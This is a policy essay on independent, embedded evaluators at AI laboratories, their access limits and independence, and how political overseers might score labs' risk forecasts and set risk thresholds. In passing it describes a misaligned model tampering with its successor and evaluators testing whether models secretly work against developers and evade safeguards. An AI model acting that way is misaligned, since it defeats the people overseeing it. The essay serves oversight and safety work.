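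The technology news site The Decoder describes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory outside testing of AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. The agency would have formal authority over the laboratories, but without enough experts it would still approve whatever they recommended.

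### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A test of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo adds that July's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose far too early in development for a final test to catch.

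In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team continuing, "employee-like" access (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The team would report incidents, help assess how the company trains models and check whether it follows its own safety practices. One of his reasons is that, although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would adopt the same approach.

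Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR access to its internal systems in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to those systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings.

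OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. The terms vary a good deal between the two companies and among their evaluators:

| Evaluator | Subject | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
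| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first assessment covers only that run |
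| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides what access to grant; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the evaluators, supports him on the facts, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

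Evaluators' limited access to employees is an especially important constraint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, via HeadTopics).

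Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't find other evidence, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limited its conclusions. An employee might also have told an evaluator about the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who reads their reports?

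Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's expectations of an evaluator, including that it hold no equity in the company it evaluates. But Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture could still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR does.

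The companies also choose who evaluates them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more generally to the AI industry policing itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. Both companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to using independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder lists among the bills Anthropic backed, requires outside auditors. A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to end the arrangement after a bad report, but it wouldn't guarantee independence if the company could still choose its auditor.

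Amodei's model for embedded evaluators comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. This is closer to the Fed's work as a bank regulator than to the way it sets interest rates. The comparison makes the AI arrangements look stronger than they are, because a bank supervisor works for the government and can order a bank to change, while METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a release. Even supervisors with legal powers can fail. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Fed supervisors had found serious weaknesses there but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

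FOMC participants receive the whole staff forecast while it is still confidential, which suggests a better way to handle secrets. Governments don't receive AI evaluators' reports on these terms. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from Transluce's public report, and the complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If political members oversaw a laboratory, they should receive the complete version too, along with a list of what evaluators asked to see and were refused. This recommendation is also an inference, and following it would create a security problem, since every additional reader could leak information useful to attackers or competitors.

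Publishing what insiders say can make them more guarded, as it seems to have done at the FOMC. Employees of an AI company might react similarly if they expected an evaluator's report to quote them. That is a good reason for the private staff interviews that METR has proposed.

### Predictions that overseers can score

Better access would help political members learn what a lab knows, but they would still need to check whether its judgment is good. Nobody can score the accuracy of a rating such as "low" without first giving it a number.

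Members could instead ask for probabilities of smaller events that will either happen or not within a few months. The laboratory's staff, government experts and outside evaluators would each forecast the same list, which might include events like these:

- An outside team gets around a new model's biological safeguards within 30 days of its release.
- METR finds a type of misbehavior that the company's own monitoring had missed.
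- The company reports a serious security incident before the end of June.

The Brier score is a standard way to compare probability forecasts. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 5 percent scores (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.05² = 0.0025 if it doesn't.

Suppose there are 40 independent events, and each has a true chance of 20 percent. The laboratory gives every event 5 percent, and an outsider gives every event 20 percent. On average, eight of the events happen, which gives these expected scores:

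laboratory: (8 × 0.95² + 32 × 0.05²) ÷ 40 = 0.1825

outsider: (8 × 0.80² + 32 × 0.20²) ÷ 40 = 0.16

The outsider has the right probabilities and still scores 0.16, because nobody can tell in advance which eight events will happen. The laboratory's overconfidence adds only 0.0225 to that, the square of the 15-point gap between its forecast and the true rate. The laboratory's score of 0.1825 would mean little by itself, so members need a rival forecast to compare it with.

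Luck can also change the ranking. The outsider beats the laboratory if at least six of the forty events happen, which has about an 84 percent chance. With exactly five events the two tie, and with fewer the laboratory wins. If the true rate had been 5 percent, as the laboratory thought, the outsider would have won only about 1 percent of the time. Forty events are therefore enough for a useful test, provided they are independent. If ten of them depend on the same monitoring system, members have much less evidence than forty independent events would provide.

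The Fed's record suggests two additions. One is a naive forecast, such as the share of similar events that happened last year, because experts don't always beat simple rules. The other is a record of political members' own probabilities, which they should write down both before and after reading the lab's forecast. The earlier numbers would show what members knew on their own, and the later ones would show whether they improved on the lab's forecast. FOMC participants forecast only after reading the staff's numbers, so it is hard to separate what they knew on their own from what they added to the staff's forecast.

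An AI laboratory has more control over the outcomes than a central bank's forecasters do. Fed staff don't compile the inflation figures, but a laboratory can delay a test, retrain a model until it passes, or define "serious incident" narrowly. Someone outside the laboratory would therefore have to write the questions and determine the outcomes.

A laboratory could also give its overseers one set of probabilities and use another internally. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similar worry about mandatory risk reports. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, that is separate from its own safety policy. He doesn't see how to specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. Embedded evaluators could help by checking whether the forecasts match those the company's own risk teams use.

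Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not work for rare catastrophes. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 per case, there is a 96 percent chance that none happens in 40 cases. When none happens, the lowest forecast gets the best score. A laboratory that called catastrophe impossible would then beat one that correctly said 1 in 1,000, so members who relied on these scores would favor laboratories that understate the risk.

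Accurate forecasts of smaller events would still be some evidence of a lab's good judgment. If events that its staff call 5 percent likely happen 20 percent of the time, members have a reason to doubt its other estimates. But they cannot correct its estimate of catastrophe by multiplying it by four, because that estimate may depend on different assumptions.

### Who estimates the risk, and who decides what is tolerable?

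Anthropic currently estimates the risks of its own models and sets the thresholds for judging them. A joint laboratory could divide these jobs. Its staff would be responsible for the risk estimate and have to explain it if it proved wrong, while political members would decide in advance how much risk to accept. Svensson proposed a similar division for central banks, and Britain has a version of it. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it.

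*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the closest proposal for AI, a law to regulate the most advanced models. Under this law, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a qualified agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security. Government could stop a training run as well as a release. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on AI's capabilities the same day, but Parekh notes that they gave government no role in enforcing them.

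Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The ban would leave much less to case-by-case judgment, because legislators would already have decided that no risk from such systems is tolerable. Somebody would still have to judge which systems humans can control.

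With a numerical limit, members would also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose they accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from a release. The staff's best estimate is 1 in 20,000, but they think the chance could plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,000. The release would meet the limit if members used the best estimate, but not if they used the high one. Which one to use depends on how cautious members want to be, so they should decide before they see the numbers for a particular model.

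If members then depart from the estimate, they should record why. One might put the risk at 1 in 3,000 because the staff's tests left out contractors' accounts, a factual dispute that evaluators can investigate. Another might accept the staff's figure but want to take more risk because a competitor is close behind, a political choice for which voters can hold him responsible. Policymakers at Sweden's Riksbank can object to an official forecast by name, though political members might object less freely if their governments had to defend every objection.

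This division would be harder to maintain at an AI laboratory than at a central bank. Statisticians regularly publish an inflation rate to compare with the target, but no statistic would show that a release had carried a risk of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. The staff would also know the limit. If it were 1 in 10,000, a laboratory that wanted to release its model would have an obvious reason to estimate the risk at 1 in 11,000. Evaluators who had seen the earlier drafts could tell members whether the estimate had changed, and why.

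The estimate involves value judgments, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Members should therefore approve that definition and see the main assumptions, even if they leave the calculation to the staff. The argument for this arrangement is an inference from central banks.

### When should members overrule the laboratory?

Even with all these tools, political members could make worse decisions than the laboratory. FOMC members knew a lot about the economy, but from 1979 to 2001 the Committee's departures from the staff's inflation forecasts together added no detectable information. Politicians with less expertise might block a useful model because of a vivid but unlikely danger, or approve a dangerous one because another country seemed to be ahead.

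If members accepted every assessment, they would still vote, but the lab would in effect decide, even when it stood to gain from the release. They would also learn little about the lab's judgment if they never asked for a second opinion.

Members could reasonably delay a model the lab considers safe over one important unanswered question, but they should demand strong independent evidence before they override a lab's warning. Waiting loses time and some of the model's benefits, while releasing a model the lab considers dangerous may do permanent harm. This rule comes from comparing those consequences, and nobody has tested it on a real governing body.

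A delay also lets political members act on doubt without claiming to know better than the experts. Amodei suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days.

Waiting helps only if somebody can use the time to find the problem. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm, a disaster would do 10,000, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. If evaluators have a 20 percent chance of finding the danger in time to prevent it, the delay prevents 0.001 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 2 units of harm on average, twice as much as it does. If limited access reduces that chance to 5 percent, the delay prevents only half a unit, and members would do better not to wait.
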